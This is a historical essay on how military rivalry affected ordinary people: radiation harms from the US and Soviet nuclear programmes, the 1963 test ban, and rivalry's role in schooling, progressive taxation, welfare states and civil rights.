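Borrowing from abroad can postpone the loss of consumption. In the example at the start of this section, people on the slow path consume only 60 in the second decade because 50 goes to arms. If the country borrows 20 from abroad, they can consume 80 and repay the loan with interest in the third decade, by which time the danger may have passed. If the country borrows at home, somebody still has to consume less now unless there are idle workers and factories, because the steel and labour that go into tanks this year can't also go into houses. The Kiel Institute's *Guns and growth*, a review of research on past military build-ups, concludes that they have not usually come entirely at the expense of private consumption. Extra demand can put unused resources to work, as it did in the United States in 1940.

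Military build-ups raise public debt and taxes. Debt rises by an average of about 7 per cent of GDP within three years of the start of a build-up, and by 14 per cent in wartime, according to the IMF text in Global Issues. The Kiel Institute reports that more than a decade after rearmament began, average tax revenue in the countries that Marzian and Trebesch studied was still 20 to 30 per cent above its original level, and top tax rates were about 15 percentage points higher. But most of the money comes from income and sales taxes that nearly everyone pays, as Phillips and Trebesch (2026) explain in their podcast, *Guns and Butter*.

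A government that avoids debt may instead arm too slowly. The Kiel Institute's *Germany and Europe should finance rising military spending through borrowing* blames Britain's caution about its budget in the 1930s for leaving it poorly prepared for war in 1939. The institute was arguing for more borrowing, so the example suited its case. British officials at the time called sound finance the "fourth arm of defence" because they expected a long war in which credit would matter as much as aircraft. They were partly right, but credit would help only if Britain avoided defeat in the first year.

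A government with low debts and a reliable tax system can meet a sudden threat by borrowing, without taking food or medicine from anyone that year, so its slack depends on more than the strength of its army. The Soviet government had little such slack in 1930. It had refused to pay the tsars' foreign debts in 1918, so foreigners would lend it little beyond short-term credit for machinery, and most of its people were peasants with small cash incomes to tax. This helps explain why it cut consumption so sharply, although it could still have stopped exporting grain in 1932.

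## Nuclear weapons programmes that exposed a state's own citizens

The United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear weapons out of fear of each other, and both exposed some of their own people to radiation without telling them. Soviet villagers had known in 1932 that the state was taking their grain, but less than twenty years later, villagers in the southern Urals drank from a river without knowing that a plutonium plant upstream was emptying its waste into it. American uranium miners in the same years didn't know how dangerous the air in their mines was.

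Rivalry can produce this kind of harm because officials notice at once when a delay sets them back, while a cancer caused by radiation may take ten years or more to appear. Officials in a hurry tend to start work before anyone has finished checking that it is safe. Secrecy makes this worse, because people can't refuse or complain about a risk they don't know about, and outside scientists can't point out mistakes. Governments also put test sites and plutonium plants in remote places, where the few people nearby are often poor and easy to ignore.

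But secrecy can also hide carelessness unrelated to an enemy, and records of officials' private meetings help to tell the two apart.

Scientists measure radiation doses in milligrays (mGy) or millisieverts (mSv), which are equal for most of the radiation in fallout. Natural sources give most people 2 or 3 mSv a year. Among survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, a dose of 1,000 mSv raised the risk of solid cancers by roughly half.

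### The Nevada tests and the town downwind

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American bomb programme, began testing in Nevada in January 1951. It already had a site in the Pacific, but Nevada was closer to the laboratories and saved scientists' time. On 19 May 1953, a test dropped fallout on St George, a small town in Utah, where instruments recorded up to 6 roentgens (roughly 60 mSv). Officials told people to stay indoors until noon.

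The Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 865* (1953) records that, two days later, the general manager asked whether pressure to keep to the schedule made the test staff more likely to take chances. Alvin Graves, a scientist who helped run the tests, said it did not, although tired people could make mistakes at the end of a long series. He also said that nobody had written down the rules for deciding when to fire, and agreed that the commission had been lucky to avoid worse.

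The next day, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 866* (1953), the commissioners discussed an extra bomb, considerably larger than any yet fired in Nevada. They considered how much more time and money it would take to test it in the Pacific. One commissioner, the physicist Henry Smyth, thought that exploding the bomb high above the ground in the right weather would be safe, and was more worried about public relations. The AEC fired the bomb in Nevada two weeks later.

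The Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1062* (1955), a transcript from February 1955, shows the trade-off most clearly. Senator Clinton Anderson had written that the weather met the safety rules on only about one day in twenty-five, and asked whether the larger tests should move to the Pacific. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, said he would send the two largest bombs there if the decision were his alone, and guessed that this would take 60 to 90 days. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, thought the move would set the weapons programme back a lot, and a third, Thomas Murray, insisted that nothing must interfere with the test series. Strauss said the tests "apparently always plaster" St George. The tests stayed in Nevada, and on 1 March the commissioners let the next one go ahead despite a forecast of slight fallout near the town, according to the commission's *Meeting No. 1063*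 (1955).

The commissioners did not mention the Soviet Union in the recorded discussion, though they would all have known it was the reason for the tests. They had safety rules and had already let the weather delay the series by a week. But the United States had more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1955, so a three-month delay would probably have done it little harm.

That April, Strauss gave the public a more reassuring account, saying that fallout from Nevada had "barely added" to natural radiation, according to the newspaper report *Dangers from Tests*.

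### Iodine in milk

Strauss's statement left out the most widespread danger, which was the iodine-131 in fallout. It settled on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank it. CDC's *Summary of the National Cancer Institute Report* gives the average thyroid dose across the country as 20 mGy, roughly what natural radiation delivers to the thyroid in twenty years. From milk, young children received at least ten times the dose that adults did. A child born in Salt Lake City in October 1951 would typically have received 130 mGy, compared with 3 mGy for one born in Los Angeles.

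The National Cancer Institute estimated that the Nevada tests will cause 49,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer over the lifetimes of those exposed, with a 95 per cent uncertainty range of 11,300 to 212,000. The central figure assumes that iodine-131 does about two-thirds as much harm as the same dose of X-rays. If it does only a tenth as much, the estimate falls to 7,500.

*Exposure of the American People to Iodine-131 from Nevada Nuclear-Bomb Tests* (1999), a review of this work by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, concluded from cancer records that the true number of thyroid cancers is probably in the lower part of the National Cancer Institute's range. Ninety per cent of patients with this type of thyroid cancer are alive thirty years after diagnosis.

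Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so milk stored as powder for a month would have lost more than nine-tenths of it. Advising parents to use powdered milk after a test would have cost very little. But scientists did not fully understand the health effects of iodine-131 in the 1950s, and the AEC would have had to admit publicly that milk might be unsafe.

### The uranium miners

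In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission offered a guaranteed price for all the uranium ore American mines could produce. Several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work on the Colorado Plateau. The mines contained radon, a radioactive gas that decays into particles that lodge in the lungs.

*The Uranium Miners* describes what federal officials knew about the danger of radon in uranium mines. It is a chapter in the 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Bill Clinton appointed to investigate the government's radiation research. Doctors had reported in 1879 that lung cancer killed about three-quarters of the miners in the mountains between Germany and Bohemia, and the first measurements in American mines found even more radon than in the European mines. By early 1951, federal health officials believed that radon would probably injure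 the American miners and that ventilation could remove it.

The Public Health Service needed the mine owners' permission to enter the mines and study the miners, and got it by agreeing not to alarm the men. Duncan Holaday, who led the study, later testified that "you knew perfectly well you were not doing the correct thing". In 1959 the government gave the miners a pamphlet that mentioned lung cancer but didn't say how large the risk was. It set its first enforceable standard in 1967. By 1990, 410 of the 4,100 miners in the study had died of lung cancer, when about 75 would have been expected.

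The AEC treated beryllium, a toxic metal also used in bombs, differently from uranium. When beryllium killed workers and people living near a factory, newspapers reported the deaths, and the AEC's New York office made its contractors meet exposure limits. Nobody fell ill from beryllium after the limits took effect. The same office proposed health requirements for uranium contracts, but the AEC decided that it had no legal authority over the mines and took uranium buying away from that office.

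The bomb programme needed both materials, so urgency can't explain the difference. ACHRE thought the main reason was that beryllium made people ill quickly and in public view, while the miners' cancers took more than a decade to appear.

A federal judge who ruled against the miners in 1984 accepted that the government had needed a steady supply of uranium and had feared that warnings would make men quit. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) found no record of officials giving national security as a reason for leaving the mines unventilated, though security concerns could still have had an indirect effect. Merril Eisenbud, who had proposed the uranium health rules, suggested that during the Cold War nobody would have paid much attention to the long-term health of a small group of miners.

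Better ventilation might still have slowed production for a while. In 1960 a Colorado official reportedly said that 98 per cent of the state's mines would have to stop work to meet one proposed standard. But in July 1959 the AEC had begun inspecting the mines it leased out, closing sections until the operators fixed them, and radon levels there fell sharply within ten months. Speed also mattered less by then, because the AEC had announced in 1957 that it didn't need uranium production to grow further.

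### Soldiers and hospital patients

More than 200,000 American servicemen were present at nuclear tests. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) limited its own test staff to 3 roentgens in thirteen weeks and kept them at least seven miles from an explosion. *The Bomb Tests*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, describes how the military asked to put troops about four miles away because it wanted realistic training. The AEC's medical director objected on safety grounds, but its chairman let the military go ahead. In 1953 the military allowed its troops 6 roentgens per test series.

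Of the 17,062 people who took part in that year's series, only 2,282 are known to have had their own film badge, which measures radiation dose. Some units had one badge per platoon. The surviving badges suggest an average dose of about 6 mSv across all the tests. From this, ACHRE estimated about 106 extra cancer deaths among some 220,000 men, of whom about 48,000 would eventually die of cancer anyway. A small group of officers who volunteered to go closer probably received about 240 mSv each.

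At a military meeting in 1950, one participant argued that many men sent on atomic missions would not come back, so the chance of cancer twenty years later was "just of no significance to us". One would expect someone preparing for a major war to reason this way. The army may have learned something useful from putting soldiers near explosions, but it gained nothing from failing to measure their doses. Medical officers could also refuse, as in 1952, when the Navy's medical bureau rejected a plan to spray radioactive material on ships for training.

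Between 1945 and 1947, researchers from the wartime bomb programme injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, and polonium or uranium into 11 others. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, they wanted to learn how the body handles these materials so they could protect weapons workers. This aim was reasonable, but it didn't require withholding information from patients, except perhaps in 1945, when plutonium was still secret.

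### The plutonium plant at Mayak

The Soviet Union produced its first plutonium early in 1949 at Mayak, a secret complex in the southern Urals, and tested a bomb that August. From 1949 to 1956 the plant released liquid waste into the Techa, and about 98 per cent of the radioactivity entered the river before the end of November 1951. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, count 41 villages downstream, with 23,500 people. Tatars and Bashkirs, two mostly Muslim minorities, made up 24 per cent of the exposed population.

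Officials began restricting use of the upper river in 1951 and moved about 7,500 people away between 1953 and 1961. By then these villagers had already received most of their radiation dose, which averaged between 35 and 1,700 mSv depending on the village. Long-term studies found more leukaemia and solid cancers among riverside residents with higher doses. The village of Muslyumovo, which is almost entirely Bashkir, was still inhabited in 2004, when strontium in the river there was six times the level at which Russian rules require action.

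In 1957 a waste tank at Mayak exploded and contaminated an area with 270,000 inhabitants. The government evacuated about 10,200 of them.

Workers at Mayak also received very large radiation doses, averaging around 200 mGy a year or more until 1953, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*. They had no individual breathing protection against plutonium dust until about 1958. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the high exposures to poor knowledge of the materials and notes that doses were much lower at Hanford, the American plutonium plant. Hanford had started earlier and was making more plutonium, so high output didn't require doses as high as Mayak's.

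The Soviet Union did have more reason to hurry. At the end of 1950 it had perhaps five bombs and the United States about three hundred. Storing all the waste in tanks might have slowed the plant down. But late in 1951 Mayak began sending its most radioactive waste to Lake Karachay, a small lake on the site with no outflowing river, and it could presumably have done this two years earlier. The lake was not a permanent solution, since wind blew contaminated dust off its dried bed in 1967. Wells for the villages would have been cheaper still. Officials eventually dug them, but a warning in 1949 would have drawn attention to a secret plant.

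### Totskoye and Semipalatinsk

On 14 September 1954 the Soviet army dropped an atomic bomb near Totskoye, in the steppe south-west of the Urals, and sent about 45,000 soldiers through a mock battle in the area. The soldiers had to promise to keep the exercise secret. Reliable dose records are scarce, so estimates of how many later fell ill are little more than guesses.

The main Soviet test site was near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where 111 of 456 nuclear explosions took place in the open air or at ground level. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the hydrogen bomb tested there in August 1953, recalled that his colleagues recognised the danger from fallout only shortly before the test. They decided to evacuate the nearby villages rather than drop the bomb from an aircraft, which would have reduced local fallout but delayed the test by months. This was similar to the choice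 the AEC faced over St George, although the Soviet officials did move people away.

Studies of the villagers disagree about how much radiation they received. *Studies of Health Effects from Nuclear Testing* (Grosche, Zhunussova and colleagues, 2015) reports an average dose of about 90 mGy and a maximum of 630 mGy in a group of villagers, using a method jointly developed by American and Russian scientists. It also reports more thyroid nodules at higher doses but no effect on deaths from heart disease.

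Dyussupov, Kissina and colleagues (2026), in *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality*, used Kazakhstan's official method and estimated a median dose of 864 mSv, higher than the maximum in the other study. They found that at one point, cancer death rates in exposed districts were six times those in a comparison district. Data from the Japanese survivors suggest that radiation alone could not have had so large an effect, even at the higher doses, so the districts probably differed in other ways, such as smoking, diet or how well doctors diagnosed cancer. Their statistical model, which adjusts for age and sex, gives a much smaller effect, with the odds of dying from cancer rising about 5 per cent for each 100 mSv. The tests probably did cause extra cancers near Semipalatinsk, but the number is very uncertain.

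### Hiding the harm and paying for it

The Soviet and US governments both studied exposed people without telling them why. Soviet doctors examined villagers near Semipalatinsk from a clinic that officially dealt with brucellosis, a disease of livestock. In 1947, the US Atomic Energy Commission decided to keep wartime human experiments secret because it feared lawsuits and the effect on public opinion. It did so even in cases where the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments later found no mention of national security.

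American secrecy was easier to break than Soviet secrecy. Congress held hearings on fallout in the 1950s, newspapers argued about it, and by the late 1970s hundreds of people had filed claims against the government. But the National Cancer Institute published the results of its iodine study only in 1997, about six years after it had finished most of the work. Soviet citizens had no comparable way to press their government for information, and foreign scientists could not study the Urals properly until the 1990s. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) describes how the United States stopped funding that work after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

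Congress first offered compensation in 1990, under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act. The programme lapsed in June 2024 because the House of Representatives did not vote to renew it (Ploughshares, *Historic Expansion of RECA Passes in Reconciliation Bill*). Congress revived and expanded it in July 2025 in a large tax and spending law.

Under the current rules, set out in the Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, people can claim $100,000 if they spent a qualifying period, usually a year, in an area affected by fallout and later developed one of the listed cancers. These areas now include all of Idaho, New Mexico and Utah. People present at atmospheric tests, and uranium workers employed for at least a year before 1991, can claim the same amount if they have a listed disease. The 2025 law also added people who lived near wartime nuclear waste in parts of Missouri,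 Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska, who can claim at least $50,000. Claimants don't have to prove that radiation caused their illness. Claims close on 31 December 2027. The Office of Representative Moylan (2026), promoting a bill to widen the programme again, says the law still excludes some exposed communities.

In 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Kazakhstan and Russia passed laws to help victims. Democracy did not prevent the harm in the United States, but doses there were generally much lower than in the Soviet Union, and people could sue and campaign without waiting for the system of government to change. Most miners still waited about forty years for compensation, and many died before receiving it.

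### What speed required

| Harm | What would have reduced it | Likely cost to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer among uranium miners | Ventilation, required by contract | Dearer ore and some temporary closures |
| Fallout near Nevada | Testing the larger bombs in the Pacific | Two or three months, perhaps more |
| Iodine in children's milk | Advice to use powdered milk after tests | Little money, but public alarm |
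| Unrecorded doses among soldiers | A film badge for each man | Almost nothing |
| Injections without consent | Asking the patients | Some loss of secrecy in 1945 |
| Waste in the Techa River | Using the lake, digging wells, moving villagers early | Modest, but a risk to secrecy |

Rivalry clearly explains why the United States and the Soviet Union built and tested these weapons quickly, but it explains their treatment of people less well. Concern for the schedule influenced decisions about the Nevada tests, and Soviet fear of an American monopoly probably contributed to the haste at Mayak. The records on the miners and the patients, however, mostly describe disputes over legal authority and fear of embarrassment.

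Most of the radiation exposure did not add to the power that states gained from nuclear weapons. Testing close to home saved time, and not warning uranium miners about radiation may have kept some of them at work. But the US Atomic Energy Commission set the price of ore and could have paid for both safer mines and higher wages.

Health clearly suffered among uranium miners and the villagers along the Techa River. National life expectancy rose in both the United States and the Soviet Union during the 1950s, so national averages would not show this harm. In most cases, each country could have kept up with the other under gentler policies. The strongest evidence is that both later moved their tests underground and kept developing new warheads for decades.

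### The 1963 test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but no treaty bound them. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the next month it exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union and exploded dozens of bombs over the Pacific in 1962. Each government could argue that it would fall behind if it alone stopped testing.

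In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty is an example of a common rule that binds all competitors at once, like the shared standards governments sometimes adopt for labour and tax. Each side gave up a convenient way of testing only because the other did too.

The treaty was possible largely because it left out underground tests. Negotiators had failed to agree on a complete ban because the Americans wanted inspectors to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes, and the Soviet government would accept very few visits. Explosions in the atmosphere leave debris detectable from abroad, so banning them required no inspectors. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders, and fallout had become a political problem because radioactive strontium was turning up in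 the teeth of children far from any test site. There were too few uranium miners to create comparable political pressure, and the federal standard to protect them came four years after the treaty.

The ban did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more than 800 tests in Nevada between 1961 and 1992, nearly all of them underground, compared with 119 before the pause. Grosche and colleagues report that later tests at Semipalatinsk caused little or no contamination outside the site, apart from four explosions in the 1960s meant for civil engineering. But *Assessment of Health Status in Populations* describes leaks of radioactive gas from some underground tests until the late 1980s.

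Testing in Nevada had already moved almost entirely underground in 1961, so the treaty's main benefit was to end the much larger explosions in the Pacific and the Soviet Arctic. The tests had nearly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere. Atmospheric levels peaked around the time of the treaty and have fallen since.

France and China refused to sign. France had tested its first bomb only in 1960 and China had not yet tested one, so a ban would have held back their weapons programmes more than those of countries that had already carried out hundreds of tests. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

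## When rivalry led states to treat people better

The American and Soviet governments could injure uranium miners and villagers without losing much military strength, because a bomb programme needs few people and can replace most of them. A mass army needs nearly everyone, so when the European powers called up millions of men within weeks in August 1914, a government whose young men were mostly sick, illiterate or hostile to it went to war at a disadvantage. This dependence raises *a* in the welfare-share formula, so even a ruler who cares only about power has reason to spend more on people.

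Rivalry between states can improve how people are treated in three ways. A state that wants people fit for service may feed them, educate them and give them medical care, whether or not they ask. People whose cooperation the state needs can bargain for something in return, such as the vote or heavier taxes on the rich. A government that fears its citizens will come to prefer a rival's system may also improve their lives, including the lives of people who are of no use to an army.

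These routes should benefit different people. Concern about physical fitness should mainly help children and young men. Bargaining should achieve more where people can vote, strike or refuse to serve. Fear of a rival system should matter most where that system has sympathisers, even in countries that stay out of wars.

### Railways and the size of armies

Before railways, local food supplies limited the size of armies. Carts could not carry enough food for a very large force, so armies lived off nearby farms and had to move on when the food ran out. Railways removed this limit. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. France had about 730,000 soldiers in 1794, at the height of its revolutionary call-up, or 2.7 per cent of its population. In the First World War it had more than five million,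 over 15 per cent.

After 1859, when an army first made heavy use of railways, great powers at war fielded about two million more soldiers on average than before. Each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. Governments planning for war might have built more railways, which would exaggerate the effect of railways on army size, but Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that such governments tended to take over existing lines rather than build more. They found no general jump in army size after the French Revolution, although many scholars say mass armies began then.

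Mass armies also changed who served. Earlier recruiters looked for men poor enough to accept miserable pay, and richer families could usually buy their way out of conscription where it existed. Apart from Prussia, the great powers made conscription universal only from the late nineteenth century. From then on, the health and loyalty of the whole male population mattered to generals, and prosperous voters had sons in the army.

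Armies at war shrank again after 1970, by more than a million soldiers on average. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to weapons that can strike accurately from far away, such as cruise missiles. This part of their argument is weaker, because the link between missiles and smaller armies disappears when they leave out the two world wars. Great powers have fought few large wars since 1970, so they may have had small armies because they didn't need big ones.

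### Teaching soldiers to read

In the 1860s about a fifth of French citizens spoke only a local dialect. Napoleon III's education minister wanted to expand schooling, but the emperor let the legislature defeat the plan. Prussia then beat France in 1870, and many French people credited Prussia's schoolteachers. In the early 1880s Jules Ferry, the new republic's education minister, abolished fees in public elementary schools, made attendance compulsory from six to thirteen and required a school in every village with more than twenty children of that age. France lost the war and became a republic at almost the same time, so its case can't show which mattered more to the reforms.

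Japan is a clearer case because it expanded schooling without democracy. In 1872 its new leaders made four years of school compulsory. They knew that educated subjects might be harder to rule, but thought an ignorant population was the bigger danger. Many families objected, and taxpayers destroyed at least two thousand schools, close to a tenth of the total. Even so, the share of children enrolled rose from 28 per cent in 1873 to 98 per cent in 1910.

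Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2014), in *Education and Military Rivalry*, looked for the same pattern in 137 countries between 1830 and 2001. They compared each country with itself over time, allowed for worldwide trends and left out years of war. Countries had about 55 more primary pupils per 10,000 inhabitants when they had a military rival, and about 100 more if they had fought a war in the previous ten years. The average was 1,054, so these are increases of roughly 5 and 10 per cent.

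Nationalism might lead a government both to pick quarrels and to build schools, so the two could occur together even if rivalry did not increase schooling. To get around this, Aghion and colleagues used rivalries between a country's neighbours and other states, over which the country had less control. Enrolment was about 110 pupils per 10,000 higher when neighbours had such rivalries, but these rivalries made a country only 13 percentage points more likely to have a rival of its own. If they affected schooling in no other way, having a rival would have to raise enrolment by about 840 pupils per 10,000 (110 divided by 0.13), or four-fifths of the average. That is implausibly large, so neighbours' rivalries probably coincided with something else that raised enrolment.

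Most of the results also lose statistical significance under a stricter calculation that doesn't treat one country's figures for successive years as independent evidence. When Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019) published the study in a journal, they described the main result as an association between military threats and schooling. The French and Japanese histories are better evidence that fear of a rival caused the change, though they are only two cases.

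Having a rival was associated with about 225 more pupils per 10,000 in states where rulers faced real constraints, such as a strong legislature, but with no clear difference in states where they didn't. Aghion and colleagues suggest that people fight harder for a country whose wealth they share, so educating them adds more to its strength. But democracies without rivals enrolled fewer children than autocracies without rivals, which counts against the view that voters were the main force behind mass schooling.

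States could also use schools to control people. French dictation exercises taught children to obey the government, pay taxes and die for their country if necessary. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars and revolts because they worried about threats from their own people and wanted the next generation to be easier to govern.

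Aghion and colleagues can't separate the teaching of skills from the teaching of discipline or patriotism, but they find that rivalry raised enrolment only in countries that were already fairly industrial or urban. Obedient and patriotic soldiers would have been useful to any army, so this suggests that modern armies also wanted soldiers who could read and count.

Children who learned to read from a patriotic textbook could later read a union pamphlet, whatever the state's motive for teaching them. The share of Japanese women who could read rose from 8 to 68 per cent between 1865 and 1910, although women didn't serve in the army. Schooling was harsher for children who spoke Breton or another minority language, because French schools punished them for using it.

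### The rejected recruits of the Boer War

Britain had no conscription when it went to war with the two Boer republics of southern Africa in 1899, so it needed volunteers. The journalist Arnold White reported that army doctors in Manchester had turned away 8,000 of 11,000 men. In 1902 a general, Sir Frederick Maurice, claimed that only two in five men who tried to enlist became effective soldiers. The army's own figures showed a lower failure rate. Its doctors rejected about 35 per cent of the men they examined between 1893 and 1902, and the army discharged a few more as unfit within two years.

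Many people concluded that city life was ruining the British. The government appointed a committee on "physical deterioration", which reported in 1904 that it had found no evidence of a general decline. Army volunteers came mostly from the poorest families, so the rejection rate was a poor measure of everyone else's health. But the committee heard a great deal about hungry children, bad teeth and overcrowded housing, and it recommended medical inspection in schools and meals for underfed pupils.

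Parliament allowed local authorities to pay for school meals in 1906 and required medical inspections in 1907. Campaigners had wanted both for years, and a Labour member of the new parliament introduced the meals bill. Opponents had always said that feeding children would let parents neglect their duties. The war helped the reformers because they could tell imperialists and Conservatives, who cared little for socialist arguments, that hungry children would make poor soldiers.

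The link with the war is much weaker for the larger reforms that followed. In 1908 Britain introduced pensions for people over seventy, who were too old to fight. Its 1911 law on health and unemployment insurance borrowed from Germany, where Bismarck had introduced social insurance in the 1880s largely to draw workers away from socialism. Rivalry with Germany made British politicians pay attention to German methods, but they were also competing with a growing Labour Party for working-class votes.

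The school reforms probably helped children, but it is hard to say how much. Many authorities provided no meals for years. Doctors examined about 2.4 million men for military service in the last year of the First World War and placed only 36 per cent in the top grade, but most of the men examined had left school before the reforms could help them. Infant deaths in England and Wales fell from about 154 per 1,000 births in 1900 to about 105 in 1914, but that fall began before the school measures, and those measures didn't reach infants.

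### Taxing the rich because the poor had to fight

Before 1914 no country taxed high incomes at more than 10 per cent, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, an interview with the political scientist Kenneth Scheve. In countries that raised mass armies for the First World War, the average top rate rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in 1920. In comparable countries that did not, it rose only from 10 to 17 per cent. The New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* reports these figures from Scheve's book with David Stasavage.

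Scheve and Stasavage (2015), in *Taxing the Rich*, report that across twenty countries since 1800, mass mobilisation for war raised the top tax rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, while giving more people the vote had no detectable effect. They attribute the effect of mobilisation to beliefs about fairness. Most people don't think the rich should pay a higher rate merely because they are rich, but many change their minds when the state has made others bear an unequal burden, as when labourers' sons fought at the front while factory owners sold the army boots.

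Canada's government followed this reasoning openly. Its finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. In May the government announced conscription. Unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth" as well, and in July the government introduced an income tax bill.

Scheve and Stasavage argue that governments did not tax the rich simply because wars are expensive and the rich had money, since the countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most. In one of their calculations, mobilisation raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and hardly at all elsewhere, as one would expect if people were using their votes to bargain. In another calculation, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

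*The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) provides a more direct test, using the home addresses of more than 839,000 British war dead to estimate the share of conscripts from each constituency in England and Wales who died. The whole country owed the war debt, so the debt can't easily explain differences between constituencies. For each extra percentage point of local conscripts who died, left-wing parties gained about half a percentage point of the vote between 1918 and 1935. Members of parliament from places with more deaths were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the effect was greatest among Conservatives. Tchaouchev thinks the need for money mattered too, and the study doesn't rule that out.

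In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) argue from a study of up to 18 countries that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Taxes on the poor also rose. According to figures that Scheve and Stasavage reproduce, total taxes on a British income of £100 rose from about 5 per cent in 1913 to 10 per cent in 1918, while those on an income of £50,000 rose from 8 to 51 per cent.

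People also bargained for rights. In 1941 the American union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened a march on Washington by tens of thousands of Black Americans, and President Roosevelt responded by banning racial discrimination in defence industries. In 1948 Randolph told senators he would urge young men to refuse to serve in a segregated army. President Truman, who also needed Black votes in the November election, ordered equal treatment in the armed forces that July. Many army units stayed segregated until the Korean War, when commanders short of men began sending Black replacements to white units.

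States did not always reward people who helped them fight wars. British women over thirty who met a property test gained the vote in 1918, after four years of war in which many women had worked in munitions factories. French women had done similar work but did not gain the vote until 1944. New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without a major war.

### War and the growth of social spending

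Wars also led states to insure people against illness, injury and old age. *Warfare and Welfare* (Obinger, Petersen and Starke, 2018) compares Western countries as they prepared for war, fought it and dealt with its results. Preparing for war favours measures like those that followed the Boer War. During a war, a government takes control of much of the economy and needs workers not to strike. Afterwards, it has to support the injured and bereaved. After the First World War, Germany had about 1.5 million disabled veterans, half a million war widows and almost two million orphans, and supporting them used as much as a fifth of the budget.

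Japan's wartime reforms show how little these programmes needed democracy or a strong labour movement. A ScienceNordic article by one of the editors of *Warfare and Welfare* reports that Japan created a ministry of health and welfare in 1938 after intense lobbying by the military, and that national health insurance soon followed. Farmers gained access to doctors while the same government was sending their sons to die in a brutal war of conquest in China and allowing its troops to massacre civilians there.

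The gains from mass warfare went to survivors and their children. The First World War killed roughly nine million soldiers, many of them conscripts. A pension for a soldier who lost his legs in the war counts as social spending, but he would have been better off if the war had not happened.

Statistical work for the same book found that countries hit harder by the Second World War spent more on social programmes afterwards. The article in ScienceNordic describes the effect as seemingly small, but these countries spent an average of only 8.5 per cent of GDP on social programmes in the early 1950s. The effect disappeared about 25 years after the war, while social spending kept growing for other reasons.

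Countries at peace built welfare states too. Denmark introduced old-age pensions in 1891 and New Zealand did in 1898, neither of them to raise an army. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and built one of the world's most generous welfare systems, while the United States mobilised about sixteen million people in the Second World War and still has no universal health insurance. Sweden did face military pressure, and it kept conscription and prepared for invasion, but its strong unions and decades of Social Democratic government explain more of its welfare system. War seems to have brought some reforms forward and made others larger.

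### Competing for citizens' loyalty

When the Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in November 1917, they gave governments elsewhere a new reason to worry about their own workers. Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, argue that the revolution led elites to take the danger of revolt at home more seriously and to offer social reforms to reduce it. The Soviet leaders founded the Communist International, or Comintern, in 1919 to help revolutionaries in other countries, so even states far from any Russian army faced a foreign rival that backed revolt at home.

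Rasmussen and Knutsen used archives and other sources to trace how fear of revolution affected policy in Norway. Norway had been neutral in the First World War, so its leaders were not rewarding conscripts for fighting. In 1919, its Labour Party joined the Comintern and parliament legislated for an eight-hour working day. To compare countries, Rasmussen and Knutsen used signs of a credible revolutionary threat, such as whether a country had representatives at the Comintern's 1919 meeting. Countries under greater threat expanded social policies more, and some of the differences lasted for decades. But countries with representatives at the meeting may also have had stronger labour movements, which might have won reforms without a threat of revolution. The Norwegian evidence on what leaders feared is therefore important to the argument.

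After 1945 the two superpowers competed for the sympathy of people around the world, and racial segregation embarrassed the United States. The legal historian Mary Dudziak argues in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that concern for the country's image abroad helped persuade presidents and officials to support reform. In 1952, in the case that ended legal segregation in public schools, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". When a mob tried to keep Black pupils out of a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957, President Eisenhower sent troops and said on television that the country's enemies were "gloating".

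Cold War competition only partly helped civil rights. Southern politicians called the movement a communist plot, and the government took away the passports of the singer Paul Robeson and the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, who had criticised American racism to foreign audiences. Concern about the country's reputation also favoured changes that foreigners could see, such as ending segregation by law, over less visible ones, such as rehousing people in poor city districts. The most important federal laws came in 1964 and 1965, after years of protest in which Black Americans risked beatings, prison and death. These protests forced the president to act when he did, although Soviet propaganda had also given him a reason to respond.

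A government can also respond to an attractive rival by stopping people from leaving. Roughly three million people left East Germany for the West before August 1961, when its government closed the last easy route by building the Berlin Wall. In the 1970s, while guards still shot at people who tried to leave, the government spent heavily on housing and family benefits to keep citizens content. It paid for this partly with money borrowed from the West, and people had better flats than their parents.

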